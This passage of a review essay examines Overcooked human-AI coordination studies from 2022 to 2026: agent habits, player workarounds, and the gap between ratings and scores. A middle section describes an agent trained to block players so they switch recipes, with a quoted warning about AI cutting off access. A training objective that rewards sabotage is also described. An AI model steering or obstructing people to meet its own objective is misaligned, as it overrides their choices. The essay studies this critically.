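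The three agents that did not help with tomatoes made about four wrong additions in every ten games, but this count may understate their habit. An agent can make this mistake only if somebody has started a tomato soup, and a player who learned in the warm-up that the agent would spoil tomato soups could stop making them. The share of additions that were wrong is more informative. It was 100% for FCP, MEP and TrajDiv, and about 13% for HSP, which made 1.62 additions per game on average.

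Switching to onions would have been an effective workaround, since all four agents did well with people who concentrated on onion soup. A test in Distant Tomato suggests what happens when the partner never switches. One scripted partner put tomatoes in pots whenever it could and otherwise wandered. With this partner, FCP scored 15.6 points, MEP 20.1, TrajDiv 23.3 and HSP 277.9. With people in the scored stage, all four agents averaged more than 300.

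People differ from the script in too many ways for this gap to measure how much they adapted. For example, many may have chosen onions from the start because onion soup is faster. Whatever the reason, players with the three onion-cooking agents mostly avoided the situation in which those agents fail, and the agents' weakness barely affected the score.

HSP had the lowest average score of the four in Distant Tomato, even though players commonly agreed that it was the best partner there. From the two starting positions, it averaged 331.6 and 305.9 points, compared with 351.3 and 320.5 for FCP. When people preferred onions, HSP did about as well as FCP, so its lower overall average may come from games where it helped people make the slower tomato soup. The other agents gave players a reason to abandon tomatoes. The differences are small compared with the standard deviations within each condition,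 which were roughly 60 to 80 points, and only 12 people played in this kitchen.

The habit of leaving the middle pot alone in Many Orders lowered scores more. Players said that FCP, MEP and TrajDiv ignored the pot, a slight exaggeration, since these agents took between one and two soups from it per game. HSP took almost six and scored about 60 points more than the others. People seem not to have fully made up for the habit, because there would have been no such gap if they had taken over the middle pot completely and the agent had been equally productive elsewhere. Yu and colleagues counted only the soups that the agents took, so it is unclear how many the players collected from the middle pot.

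In Counter Circuit, where passing onions across the central counter helps, HSP could either pass them from the bottom or collect them at the top, and it passed onions more often than the other agents. Yu and colleagues note on their project page that when HSP started at the bottom, it tended to go to the top after passing three onions, which is enough for one soup. They regard this as flexibility, but the person at the top has to notice that the supply has stopped and then either take over the bottom or fetch onions.

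In the full results, HSP still had the highest scores in Counter Circuit. The two numbers in each cell are the average scores with the agent in the first and second starting positions.

| Kitchen | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 339.3 / 321.3 | 329.7 / 324.2 | 329.0 / 318.8 | 336.0 / 318.8 |
| Coordination Ring | 185.0 / 180.7 | 193.3 / 183.6 | 184.7 / 176.8 | 185.5 / 188.9 |
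| Counter Circuit | 127.7 / 118.3 | 136.9 / 134.5 | 112.6 / 105.0 | 158.0 / 155.2 |
| Distant Tomato | 351.3 / 320.5 | 341.9 / 313.9 | 327.1 / 316.0 | 331.6 / 305.9 |
| Many Orders | 312.4 / 321.3 | 322.0 / 319.2 | 312.9 / 334.2 | 384.3 / 380.7 |

HSP's lead over MEP in Counter Circuit is about 21 points, or one soup per game. As a rough check, one can treat each player's three repeats as a single observation, which is cautious. The lead is then a little under two standard errors from each starting position, while the lead in Many Orders is about three. (One entry in the table may be a mistake. TrajDiv and HSP have exactly the same average in the second position of Asymmetric Advantages, and the same standard deviation to two decimal places.)

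HSP's advantage with people in Counter Circuit did not appear in tests with the 2019 human models, where MEP scored 108.8 and 111.1, slightly more than HSP's 107.4 and 106.6. Yu and colleagues found that the models divided cooking and delivering between the players in a narrower range of ways than people did. *ZSC-Eval* reports a similar mismatch from a separate study with 145 people. Of the five agents tested in Counter Circuit, HSP scored highest and MEP third highest with people, but MEP scored highest and HSP third highest with human models.

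### How the preference score works

For each pair of agents A and B, Yu and colleagues calculated

preference for A over B = N_A/N − N_B/N

where N is the number of players in the kitchen, N_A is the number who ranked A above B, and N_B is the number who ranked B above A. The score is 1 if everybody prefers A, −1 if everybody prefers B and 0 if opinion is evenly split.

If 8 of the 12 players in a kitchen rank A above B and the other 4 rank B above A, the preference score for A is 8/12 − 4/12 = 0.33. Each player who switches from A to B lowers the score by 0.17, so two switches bring it to 0. A moderate preference can therefore depend on one or two players.

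If players had no real preference and ranked the two agents at random, a split of 9 to 3 or wider would occur about 15% of the time, and a split of 10 to 2 or wider about 4%. By the usual 5% standard, a preference score in a single kitchen must therefore be at least 0.67 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

The formula counts only the order in which players ranked the agents, so a player who finds A slightly smoother counts as much as one who finds B unbearable. The ranking also does not show which habit bothered the player or whether they had found a way around it. Because players ranked the agents during the warm-up, the ranking cannot reflect how they felt after six scored games with each one.

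According to the paper's main text, people consistently preferred HSP by a clear margin. In the appendix's rankings by kitchen, players strongly preferred HSP in four of the five kitchens but ranked MEP above it in the fifth, Coordination Ring.

An overall figure can hide such an exception. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people prefer HSP to MEP by 10 to 2 in each of four kitchens, but prefer MEP by 8 to 4 in the fifth. The combined result is 44 to 16, a preference of 0.47 for HSP, even though two thirds of the people in the fifth kitchen preferred MEP. "Consistently" is accurate for HSP against FCP and TrajDiv, which it also beat in Coordination Ring, but too strong for HSP against MEP, which it beat in only four kitchens.

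### The exception in Coordination Ring

The exception is surprising because one would expect people to prefer HSP in that kitchen. Blocking was the main complaint there, and HSP was reportedly the only agent that made way for the other player. FCP and TrajDiv stood waiting beside a full pot, holding a plate.

Yu and colleagues attribute the similar scores in this kitchen to a ceiling effect, meaning that all agents had reached the highest possible score. This cannot be literally true. Soups are worth 20 points each, so MEP's average of 193.3 in the first position means that some games ended at 200 or more. The other averages were between about 177 and 189, at least half a soup per game below 200. Individual scores also varied a lot, with standard deviations of about 20 to 39 points, or one to two soups. It is safer to conclude that the study did not detect a clear difference between the agents.

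People's workarounds could explain why the scores differed so little. Players reported that only HSP could recover by itself once stuck. Yet teams with the other agents delivered about nine soups per game on average, which is hardly possible if jams last long. If the reports are right, the person had to end each of these agents' jams, by stepping back or going round the other way. The evidence is indirect, because Yu and colleagues do not report how many jams occurred or how long they lasted. But this explanation fits the similar scores better than a ceiling does. In a small ring, a person can give way in only a few steps, so an agent that never yields can be irritating without lowering the score much.

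Players ranked the agents by how much they helped, and an agent that makes way can be less useful at cooking, which may explain why they ranked MEP above HSP. Their specific complaints about waiting with a plate were about FCP and TrajDiv, so MEP may have been less annoying than the general remark about stuck agents suggests. The difference may also be due to chance, since with 12 players, two people changing their minds could reverse a 7 to 5 majority.

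Later evidence gives some support to the players' ranking. *ZSC-Eval* had each of its 145 participants play one game with each of seven agents in Coordination Ring and again in Counter Circuit. In Coordination Ring, MEP scored highest, followed by FCP and then HSP. Participants' own rankings generally agreed with the scores. In the repeated games of *CooT*, played in the same kitchen, HSP scored lowest of four agents, and several players complained that it blocked their way. Both studies trained their own HSP agents, which may not have had the same habits as the one from 2023. Making way for people therefore does not seem to be a dependable result of HSP training, and may have been particular to the agent that Yu and colleagues tested.

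### What the repeated games leave out

The scored stage has some of what is needed to study learning over repeated games, because each person played repeatedly with the same agents, which did not change between games. One could compare a player's first and third games from the same position and check whether the improvement was larger with the agents that needed more working around. Because each person played with all four agents, general practice with the controls would affect results with all of them, provided the order was suitably mixed.

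Yu and colleagues average the scores from the three games rather than reporting them separately, so a player who scores 160, 180 and 200 looks the same as one who scores 180 each time. Separate scores that stayed flat would still be hard to interpret, because people may already have found their workarounds during the warm-up. Detecting this would also require recordings of the warm-up.

The behaviour counts have a similar gap because, apart from the onions passed between the two players, they cover only what the agent did. They don't include how often a person stepped back to let an agent through, took the other way round the ring, or gave up on a tomato soup after the agent had spoiled one.

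## 2022 to 2026: many episodes with the same agent

Practice, knowledge of the agent and the agent's own adjustments can all raise the score when a person plays several games with the same partner, so a study's value depends on what it compares.

In *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games*, Shih, Ermon and Sadigh (2022) compared people's first and second games with the same agent. Each of their 50 participants played ten 40-second games in Counter Circuit, two with each of five agents. The agents had learned from the 2019 recordings of human pairs, and they adapted to a new player using only that player's actions. The most successful agent represented a partner's style as a short list of numbers, φ. Its network turned the state of the kitchen, s, into a table of numbers, M(s), and the product φ × M(s) gave the agent's preference for each of the six actions. To adapt to a new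 player, the agent changed only φ, to better predict that player's moves.

In the second meeting, this agent scored 26 points on average, a little more than one soup is worth and significantly more than the other four agents. But by then the players had already played with it once and had more practice at the game, so any improvement may be partly theirs. A test with cloned human models, which do not learn, gives a better idea of the agent's share. With them, its average over the five standard kitchens rose from 21 points to 24, each with an uncertainty of about 2.

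### Twenty games with one fixed agent

McDonald and Gonzalez kept the self-play agent's network fixed for all 20 games of Cramped Room, so any trend over the games had to start with the person. They recruited 29 people and kept 23. In a separate group, pairs of people played 20 games together, and 18 of the 20 pairs remained after exclusions.

The human pairs improved steadily. People paired with the agent scored about the same throughout, with no statistically significant change, but they delivered a growing share of the soups.

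McDonald and Gonzalez think the people paired with the agent probably kept learning too. In their view, the agent can do most of the job alone, so the person's improvement is hard to see in the score. Human pairs have to work out a shared strategy from scratch, so their learning shows up in the score.

This is plausible, but a person and the agent could have delivered more soups. Two copies of the agent delivered about 7.5 per game, substantially more than a person and the agent did together. If people did get better, they must have improved in ways that didn't increase the number of soups delivered.

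The delivery counts suggest how this could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team makes five soups per game. In early games the agent delivers four and the person one, and in late games the agent delivers two and the person three. If whoever delivers a soup also fetches the dish and lifts the soup out, the person goes from three of these interactions per game to nine, and the agent does six fewer. But Cramped Room has only one pot, so the agent may just spend longer waiting for it, and the team still makes five soups even though the person has learned to do more of the work.

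Players' growing share of deliveries could be a workaround. In 2019, players learned the fixed route that self-play agents took with a soup in this kitchen and kept out of the way. A player who carries the soup avoids that conflict altogether. There are at least two other explanations. Players who have become faster with the keys will reach a finished soup before the agent more often. Players also earned a bonus of three cents per delivered dish, and some may have assumed that only their own deliveries counted. The software saves the kitchen's state and both players' actions at every step, so researchers could test the workaround explanation by checking where the person stands when the agent sets off with a soup.

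The human pairs show that 20 games are enough for people to improve in this kitchen, but they are an imperfect control. A human pair contains two beginners, so practice with the controls alone could raise its score about twice as much as the score of a person playing with an agent. McDonald and Gonzalez also recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people to them at random.

The bonus had a limit of $1.50, which a team reaches after 50 soups. A team that makes five soups per game reaches the limit after ten games and has no financial reason to improve in the other ten. Human pairs had the same limit and kept improving, but if they started more slowly, they also reached it later.

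Two other features of the study affect what it can show about workarounds. People who played with the agent first saw a simulated waiting room, and a final questionnaire asked whether they thought their partner was a human or an AI. Some may have believed they were playing with a person, and might then have waited for the partner to learn instead of working around it. The researchers also excluded anyone who was inactive at least 97.5% of the time. This is a sensible way to remove people who aren't taking part, but it could also remove people who dealt with a capable agent in Cramped Room by standing aside and letting it cook.

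McDonald and Gonzalez present their study as a demonstration of their software, not a definitive experiment. With 23 people, the study could easily have missed a small improvement. The result is a good reason to count each player's actions as well as the team's soups, but it does not show that people stop benefiting from experience with a capable agent.

### An agent that uses the last five games

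The agent in *CooT* changes how it plays from game to game, although its network stays the same, because its input includes a record of its recent games with the current partner. The network is a transformer, the type used in language models.

The researchers trained the network using 36 partners with different habits, each paired with a second agent that had learned the best response to it. Each training example contained a record of five games between one of these pairs, a separate situation in the kitchen, and the action the best-response agent would take there. Because the situation did not continue any of the recorded games, the network had to infer the partner's habits from the record and choose an action that suited them, rather than predict the next move in a sequence.

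A new player's record is empty in the first game. It grows by one after each game and holds five games at the start of the sixth. After that, each new game replaces the oldest, so in the eighth game the agent uses games three to seven.

The limit of five comes from tests with simulated partners in Coordination Ring. The average score was 33.9 points with one game on record, 34.4 with three, 41.1 with five and 36.0 with seven. The researchers think older games mislead the agent because the pair has changed how it plays since then.

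Other tests, with simulated partners that don't learn, show how much the agent can improve on its own. In Coordination Ring, it averaged 29.6 points in the first game and 39.6 over the first five, or about 42 for games two to five. In Counter Circuit, it averaged 21.3 in the first game and 21.1 over the first five, so the record of earlier games made no visible difference in those games.

In the human study, each of the 36 players played eight games of 200 steps with each of four agents in Coordination Ring. The agents came in random order and looked the same except for their colour. They were the CooT agent, an imitation agent, and versions of MEP and HSP, which the 2023 study had also compared. The imitation agent copied the trained best-response agents, not people, and chose each action using only the current state of the kitchen.

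| Agent | Average score | Collaboration rating | Adaptivity rating | Players who chose it as best | Negative comments | Comments that mention adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 51.0 ± 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 | 19 | 3 |
| MEP | 53.0 ± 5.1 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 | 11 | 4 |
| HSP | 40.5 ± 5.2 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 | 21 | 5 |
| CooT | 63.5 ± 9.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 | 13 | 9 |

The CooT agent came first on score and on all three measures of preference. Its lead over MEP is about half a soup per game. If the ± figures are standard errors, the lead is only about one standard error of the difference, so it could be due to chance. If they are standard deviations across the 36 players, chance is very unlikely to explain it.

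HSP scored about half a soup less than the imitation agent, yet players rated it higher for collaboration and adaptivity. But equal numbers of players chose HSP and the imitation agent as the best partner, and HSP received slightly more negative comments.

The comment counts are approximate. Each player wrote one comment per agent, 144 in all. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted them, and a researcher checked the results. The model was instructed to leave a comment out of the negative count if it mentioned improvement, which helps an agent that players describe as improving. The negative count includes a comment about the imitation agent that reads, in full, "Nice guy." The sorting was also inconsistent, since a comment that the CooT agent blocked the way at first but got better did not count as negative, while a comment that HSP was poor at first but improved did.

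Eight players mentioned adaptation only by the CooT agent, two only by the imitation agent, and one by both. A split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

Of the 21 comments that mention adaptation, 12 were about agents that carry nothing over from one game to the next. One player wrote of the imitation agent, "He acts stupid at first but learns very fast." That agent has no memory even within a game, so either the player had started playing differently or the later games happened to go better. A player who has found a workaround sees fewer collisions and may conclude that the agent has learned to avoid them.

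Players also described fixed agents as getting worse. One wrote that MEP followed a good shared strategy at first but later broke it, which led to frequent conflict. People who try a new plan in the fifth game may put a fixed agent in situations it handles badly, so that it seems to have forgotten how to cooperate.

Some habits lasted even when the agent did adapt. Three players complained that the CooT agent would not add an onion to a pot that already had some. One said it blocked the way less often over time but still left part-filled pots alone. Others described it standing with a plate in front of a pot. Players could take over the neglected subtask and fill the pots themselves.

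In the comments, one player said that if they took a soup the CooT agent was about to collect, the agent would do nothing for a while. Someone who learns this can leave those soups alone in the next game. Another player complained that HSP kept working against them although they used the same strategy in every game. With a fixed agent, repeating a failed strategy will usually cause the same conflict again.

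### Telling the person's learning from the agent's

A simple sum helps to separate the possible causes of a rising score. Let S(n) be the average score in the nth game with an agent:

S(n) = B + C(n) + L(n) + H(n) + A(n)

The score in a later game is the first game's score plus four gains: from practice with the controls, from learning the layout, from what the person has learned about the agent, and from the agent's adjustment to the person. A rising score shows that the total of these gains has grown, but not which of them grew.

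Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team scores 100 points in its first game and 160 in its eighth. The researchers then clear the agent's memory, and the team scores 145. Clearing the memory removes A, so A contributed 15 points. Next, they replace the agent with an unfamiliar one that is equally good with beginners, and the team scores 125. This removes both A and H, which together contributed 35 points, so H contributed 20. The remaining 25 points of improvement came from learning the controls and the layout, and a game in a new kitchen would help separate those two.

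The sum is a simplification because each partner's adjustments can depend on the other's. By the eighth game, the person has learned to play with the agent as it now behaves. Clearing the agent's memory brings back behaviour the person no longer expects, so the score may fall by more than A. The person's moves at the start of a game, before the agent comes near, are therefore better evidence of H than any change in the score.

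The agent in *CooT* would suit such a test because the researchers can clear its memory by emptying the record of past games. In a similar test, they switched the agent's simulated partner without warning, and the agent took one to six games to recover, with an average of 3.67. They did not run this test with people.

Their human study already switched people to a new agent after every eight games. With the order randomised, the average drop in score at each switch would estimate H + A for the previous agent. For the three agents that do not adjust between games, A is zero, so the drop would measure what people had learned about a fixed partner. The published human results give only one average per agent, so they don't show the drops or the improvement within each set of eight games.

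The more recent *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) does report the trend over successive games with the same agent. It used a version of the game with three recipes, each needing one ingredient from each cook's side of the kitchen. The pair has 40 steps to deliver a dish. The two cooks therefore have to settle on the same recipe without talking.

NestRL first trains a set of partners with fixed agents, each of which makes only one recipe, so that the partners learn to watch and adjust. It then freezes the partners' networks and trains the final agent with these partners. The frozen partners still respond to what the agent does, which makes them closer to people than the cloned human models of 2019 or HSP's partners with fixed preferences.

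In the user study, 25 people each played two rounds of five games with the NestRL agent and two rounds of five with PACE, another agent that adapts to its partner based on recent play. Each person had already played 11 games with scripted partners, so half or more of any early improvement with the controls had probably happened before these rounds. Teams delivered the dish in 79.6% of games with the NestRL agent and 52.0% with PACE (p = .024). Over the five games of a round, the delivery rate rose with NestRL and stayed flat with PACE, a significant difference in trend (t(24) = 2.87, p = .008).

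The same people played with both agents, in a balanced order, so general practice is a poor explanation for the difference in trends. Biswas and colleagues attribute the rise to the agent's adaptation, and players rated it as more adaptive than PACE (4.42 against 2.56 out of 7). But the players may also have found this agent easier to learn. In tests with simulated partners, it committed to a recipe first in about four games out of five, and the partners usually followed. A person who notices this can wait to see which ingredient the agent picks up and then fetch the matching one, which would raise the delivery rate even if the agent had learned nothing about the person.

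The instructions may also have limited how much people used what they had learned in earlier rounds. They told players that each of the four main rounds would bring a different partner, although each agent played in two. A player who met the same agent again had no reason to reuse what had worked with it before.

The table compares what these designs allow.

| Study | Games with each agent | Does the agent adjust between games? | Most useful comparison | What it leaves mixed together |
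|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shih and colleagues | 2 | Yes, all five | Five agents at the second meeting | The agent's adjustment and the person's learning |
| McDonald and Gonzalez | 20 | No | Deliveries by the person and by the agent | Controls, layout and knowledge of the agent |
| *CooT* | 8 in a row | One of four | The same people with adapting and fixed agents | The agent's adjustment and how easily people learn its habits |
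| Biswas and colleagues | 2 rounds of 5 | Yes, both | Trends over five games | The agent's adjustment and how easily people learn its habits |

The 20 games with a fixed agent give the clearest evidence that the person changed, but they do not show that the change was a response to that particular agent.

### When an agent blocks the way to change what the player does

In the studies so far, agents block players as a by-product of training, and the players adapt. An agent can also learn to block because the player will adapt. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to improve the play of a partner who lacked information. In one task, a soup made only of tomatoes earned double points. The players did not know this, according to Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video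 game*.

The agent learned from recordings of human pairs and did not practise with anyone. For each of the two kitchens in this experiment, Hong and colleagues recorded 20 games of 1,200 steps. They told one player about the double points and the other only that some information was missing, so the informed players had a reason to try to influence their partners.

A network then learned to summarise the partner's current strategy, z, from the last four states of the game. The agent estimated Q(s, a, z), the long-run value of taking action a in state s when the partner is following strategy z, and chose the action with the highest value. It could therefore act differently in the same position, standing in the way if the partner seemed to be heading for the onions but cooking if the partner was already going for tomatoes.

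A short block can raise the pair's score, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a pair needs 40 steps per soup, that an onion soup earns 20 points and a tomato soup 40, and that the game lasts 400 steps. If the person keeps cooking onions, the pair makes ten soups and scores 200. If the agent spends the first 15 steps blocking the onions and the person then switches to tomatoes, the remaining 385 steps are enough for nine soups and 360 points. This works only if the person stays with tomatoes once the path is clear, because an agent that has to guard the onions all game does little cooking.

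Hong and colleagues show a game in which the agent stood between the player and the onions until the player turned towards the tomatoes, then went back to its own work. They tested the agents with ten people and collected 30 games of 400 steps for each agent in each kitchen. The agent that estimated the partner's strategy scored higher than the others, including one that received the same history without learning a separate summary of the partner.

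They also paired the agents with a scripted partner that always picked up onions. All the agents scored about the same with this partner, so the steering agent's advantage depended on something that people did and the script did not. This fits the idea that the agent changed people's behaviour, but it could also have been better at helping with tomato soups that people started by themselves. The scripted partner never started any. Counting how often players switched to tomatoes soon after being blocked would distinguish the two explanations.

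As further evidence, Hong and colleagues report that teams with this agent earned much more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. Some of that difference would appear with any partner, because the pots start empty and a team earns nothing until it has fetched three ingredients, cooked them and delivered the soup. A fair test would compare it with the same difference for teams whose agent does not try to steer its partner.

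A player could find it hard to tell this kind of blocking from an ordinary habit, because in both cases the agent is in the way and the player saves time by going somewhere else. The self-play agents of 2019 followed their usual route whether or not the player had changed plans, but the steering agent moved away once the player turned from the onions. A player could test for the difference by walking towards the onions again and watching whether the agent comes back.

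Switching to tomatoes looks like a workaround when the partner is a self-play agent, but the steering agent was rewarded in training for causing that switch. The score goes up in both cases, so it does not show whether the player chose the new plan or the agent left no convenient alternative.

Steering also depends on how quickly people learn. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) studied this outside Overcooked, with a robot and a person clearing a table over three rounds. A robot that assumed people had fully learned how to respond to it did worse than one that allowed for partial learning, because it relied on lessons people had not yet learned. The same mistake in Overcooked would be to stop guarding the onions too early, and the opposite mistake would be to keep blocking a player who has already switched.

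Hong and colleagues warn that influence can do harm when an agent has the wrong objective or does not know what people value. Micah Carroll, who led the 2019 study and did not take part in this one, told Science News Explores that blocking may be acceptable in a game but could be dangerous if an AI cut off people's access to places or information. A mild version of the problem already exists in the game, because some players in the 2023 study preferred onion soup. An agent trained only to collect the tomato bonus would block them just as it would block players who did not know about the bonus.

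## 2023 to 2026: why liking and score come apart

A player may dislike an agent that gets in the way even when the team's score goes up, and the score does not measure that dislike. In Distant Tomato, for example, players commonly agreed that HSP was the best partner, although it had the lowest average score of the four agents. From 2023, researchers also asked players about particular habits, such as blocking, which makes it possible to compare players' annoyance at a habit with its effect on the number of soups delivered.

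### Asking players about blocking

In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023), 25 people each played with four agents in Cramped Room and then in Coordination Ring, after two games alone in each kitchen. After two 40-second games with an agent, they rated eight statements on a seven-point scale. One was "The AI agent frequently blocked my progress." The others covered whether the agent followed the player's lead, acted consistently and sensibly, seemed human-like and played better than the player, and whether the player trusted it and wanted to work with it again.

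The agent that Sarkar and colleagues wanted to test, CoMeDi, had learned from eight conventions, meaning ways of dividing the work that both cooks follow. They trained the conventions one after another. Each new one, π_n, had to score well when both cooks followed it but badly when one of them followed an earlier convention instead. Training minimised

L(π_n) = −J(π_n, π_n) + α J(π_n, π*) − β J_M(π_n, π*)

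where J is the average score, π* is the earlier convention that works best with the new one, and α and β are weights. The second term alone encourages sabotage. A cook can put a plate in an odd place as a signal and stop working if the partner doesn't respond, which makes two similar conventions look incompatible. The third term counters this with games that begin with moves from both conventions and then switch, without notice, to the new one alone. A cook that has stopped working loses points after the switch.

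The other agents were an ordinary self-play agent; XP, which used the same method without the third term; and ADAP, whose training partners differed in their individual moves but not necessarily in how they shared the work.

| Agent | Soups per game, Cramped Room | Soups per game, Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 4.72 | 3.68 |
| XP | 4.28 | 2.48 |
| ADAP | 3.36 | 2.24 |
| Self-play | 3.68 | 2.08 |

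In Coordination Ring, CoMeDi also came first on every survey item, including the one on blocking. Players' comments describe the other agents getting in their way. The self-play agent stood between a player and the plates while holding an onion. In Cramped Room, ADAP stood at a full pot with an onion it could not add, while the player waited behind it with a plate for the finished soup.

CoMeDi had habits too. One player wrote that "sometimes you get into a flow, which the AI breaks after a while". Sarkar and colleagues attributed this to the agent's lack of memory, since it cannot keep to a convention just because the pair has been following it. They also saw some agents in Cramped Room pick up an onion and stand still with it if the person did not fetch a plate. A player who recognised this could get the agent moving by fetching the plate.

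### Erratic and consistent partners

In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 80 people to rate nine agents on coordination, adaptation, human-likeness and frustration. Participants played one-minute games in Counter Circuit and in a new kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter. The new kitchen has onions and tomatoes, and a wrong ingredient can ruin a soup.

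The GAMMA method produces training partners with a network that compresses a recorded game into 16 numbers, called z. The network learns to predict the player's next move from z and the moves so far. New values of z produce new partners, including some whose styles lie between those of recorded players. One version, GAMMA HA, chooses values near the average for human recordings, so the agent practises mostly with human-like partners.

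Players described agents trained without GAMMA as erratic, saying they moved onions around for no evident purpose or skipped necessary steps. One player called the FCP agent inconsistent and said it had not helped with any orders. Players found FCP trained with GAMMA logical and deliberate. One noted that it moved out of the way where other agents had blocked the path, and another noticed that it began putting onions on the counter after the player had done so.

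Liang and colleagues suspect that the erratic agents had encountered situations that were not in their training, as Gessler and colleagues found for self-play agents. A player who watches an onion go back and forth sees an unreliable partner and can't easily tell which of their own moves triggered this behavior.

| Agent | Counter Circuit (mean points) | Multi-strategy Counter (mean points) |
|---|---|---|
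| FCP | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| FCP with GAMMA | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| CoMeDi with GAMMA | 72.2 | 34.7 |
| MEP | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| MEP with GAMMA | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Human-aware | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Human-aware with GAMMA | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| GAMMA HA | 91.1 | 93.1 |

For most agents, the ratings followed the scores. CoMeDi was one of two exceptions, receiving high ratings in Counter Circuit even though its score there was only seventh of nine. Liang and colleagues find the high ratings surprising because CoMeDi did badly in Multi-strategy Counter, but people can reasonably like an agent in one kitchen and not in another.

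The human-aware agents are the other exception. In Multi-strategy Counter, players rated the version with GAMMA more positively, although it scored about eight points lower. That gap was not statistically significant (p = .07), so the safer conclusion is that players preferred one of two agents with similar scores.

The published standard errors also seem too small. If every soup earned the usual 20 points, scores would be multiples of 20, so an average of 26.2 for FCP requires a standard deviation of at least 9.3 points. With one game per player, 80 players would then give a standard error of at least 1.04, but the paper reports 0.96. The analysis probably counted more observations than there were players, which would make small differences between agents look more certain than they are.

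### A higher score without less frustration

The next study from the same group found a different mismatch. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, trained an agent called GOAT with partners chosen to expose its weaknesses. A second network searched through GAMMA's values of z for the partner with the greatest regret:

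Regret = J(π_P, π_P) − J(π_P, π_C)

Here π_P is the partner and π_C is the agent in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a partner scores 100 with its own copy but 40 with the agent. The regret is the difference, 60, so the agent has something to learn from this partner. A partner that stands in a corner scores 0 with both, so its regret is 0 and a search for high regret does not favor it. When the researchers searched only for partners with whom the agent scored badly, the search selected partners that stood in a corner.

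Forty people each played one game with each of six agents, in the same two kitchens as before. In Multi-strategy Counter, GOAT scored 38% more than the previous best agent. In Counter Circuit, its score did not differ significantly from MEP's, with or without GAMMA. Players saw GOAT as more adaptable in the harder kitchen, but despite its higher score in Multi-strategy Counter, they rated it about as frustrating as the other agents.

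With 40 players, the survey could have missed a modest drop. The score tests, by contrast, overstate the evidence. One comparison has a reported p value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which 40 players' scores could produce only if the averages were more than a thousand standard errors apart. The tests must have counted something smaller than a player's game as an independent observation. The p values therefore don't help in judging the 38% lead, though it is large enough to take seriously.

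### When one agent comes first on everything

Three studies from 2026 found no such split at the top.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, wanted training partners that take unusual routes. They chose a situation in the kitchen, s̃, and subtracted a penalty from the partner's reward whenever it came close:

penalty = α / (distance from s̃ + ε)

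The weight α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the penalised situation lies on the usual path to the pot, the partner learns another path, and the agent learns to work with a partner who takes it. As training went on, the program chose fewer situations that the task depends on, such as picking up a plate, because partners that avoid them become useless.

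In the human study, 40 people each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven agents in each of the five standard kitchens. Players could not see the agents' names, and the order of the agents was balanced across players. After every game, the player rated "The AI partner and I coordinated well as a team" from 1 to 7. The agent trained with state blocking had the highest score in all five kitchens, the fewest logged collisions per delivery and the highest teamwork rating.

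The collision measure overlaps with the score because it divides blocked moves by deliveries. If two teams each have six blocked moves, the team that delivers three soups has two collisions per delivery and the team that delivers one has six, even though players got in each other's way equally often on both teams. Collisions per game would better measure how much obstruction the player had to put up with.

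*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses Burrito, a kitchen game related to Overcooked. Each agent sees only the seven-by-seven square of cells around it, so the other cook is often out of sight. The new agent, PIP, keeps an estimate of where its partner is and what the partner will probably do next. In a narrow ring-shaped kitchen, PIP scored 125.8 with simulated partners, while the next best agent, GOAT, scored 77.3.

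Sixty-six people then played with PIP, GOAT and a GAMMA agent in random order. They filled in a survey after each agent and ranked the three at the end by how easy each was to work with. PIP had the highest score, ranked first most often and led in all six survey categories.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, the most recent of the three, from November 2026, introduces CECP, an agent trained with a pool of partners across many generated kitchens. CECP also had to predict the next state of the kitchen, which requires some anticipation of the partner's move. Of the six agents in the study, CECP scored highest with the 73 players in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The players also rated it the most adaptable, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way. CECP had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other five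 agents had trained in the kitchen they were tested in.

| Study | Players | Meetings with each agent | Ratings compared with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues | 25 | Two games per kitchen | Same agent first on both in Coordination Ring |
| Liang and colleagues | 80 | One game per kitchen | Mostly alike, with two exceptions |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | 40 | One game | Top scorer in the harder kitchen was not clearly less frustrating |
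| Kang and colleagues | 40 | One game per kitchen | Same agent first on both |
| Yang and colleagues | 66 | One session | Same agent first on both |
| *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity* | 73 | One game | Same agent first on both |

This is considerable evidence that people tend to like the partner they score best with. *CooT* and *ZSC-Eval* also support this. Any explanation of why liking and score diverge has to allow for how closely they usually match.

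The agreement between scores and ratings is weaker evidence than it looks. Each of these studies introduces a new agent and compares it with older ones. If the new agent is better at nearly everything, it will come first whatever the researchers ask. Disagreements are more likely among lower-ranked agents with similar scores. In *CooT*, for instance, HSP scored lower than the imitation agent but got better ratings for collaboration.

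A good result may also raise the rating directly. A player who has just delivered several soups is likely to judge the partner kindly, and may overlook a blocked corridor that would have annoyed them in a bad game. The published comparisons also mostly use averages for each agent, so an agent can have the highest average score and rating even if many players prefer one they scored lower with.

### Work that the score leaves out

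Liang and colleagues collected ratings because people can make up for an agent's faults by doing the work themselves. The pair then scores well, but the player has walked further, waited longer or watched the agent more closely. If this explains why ratings and scores differ, players should give lower ratings to agents that required more effort from them than others with the same score.

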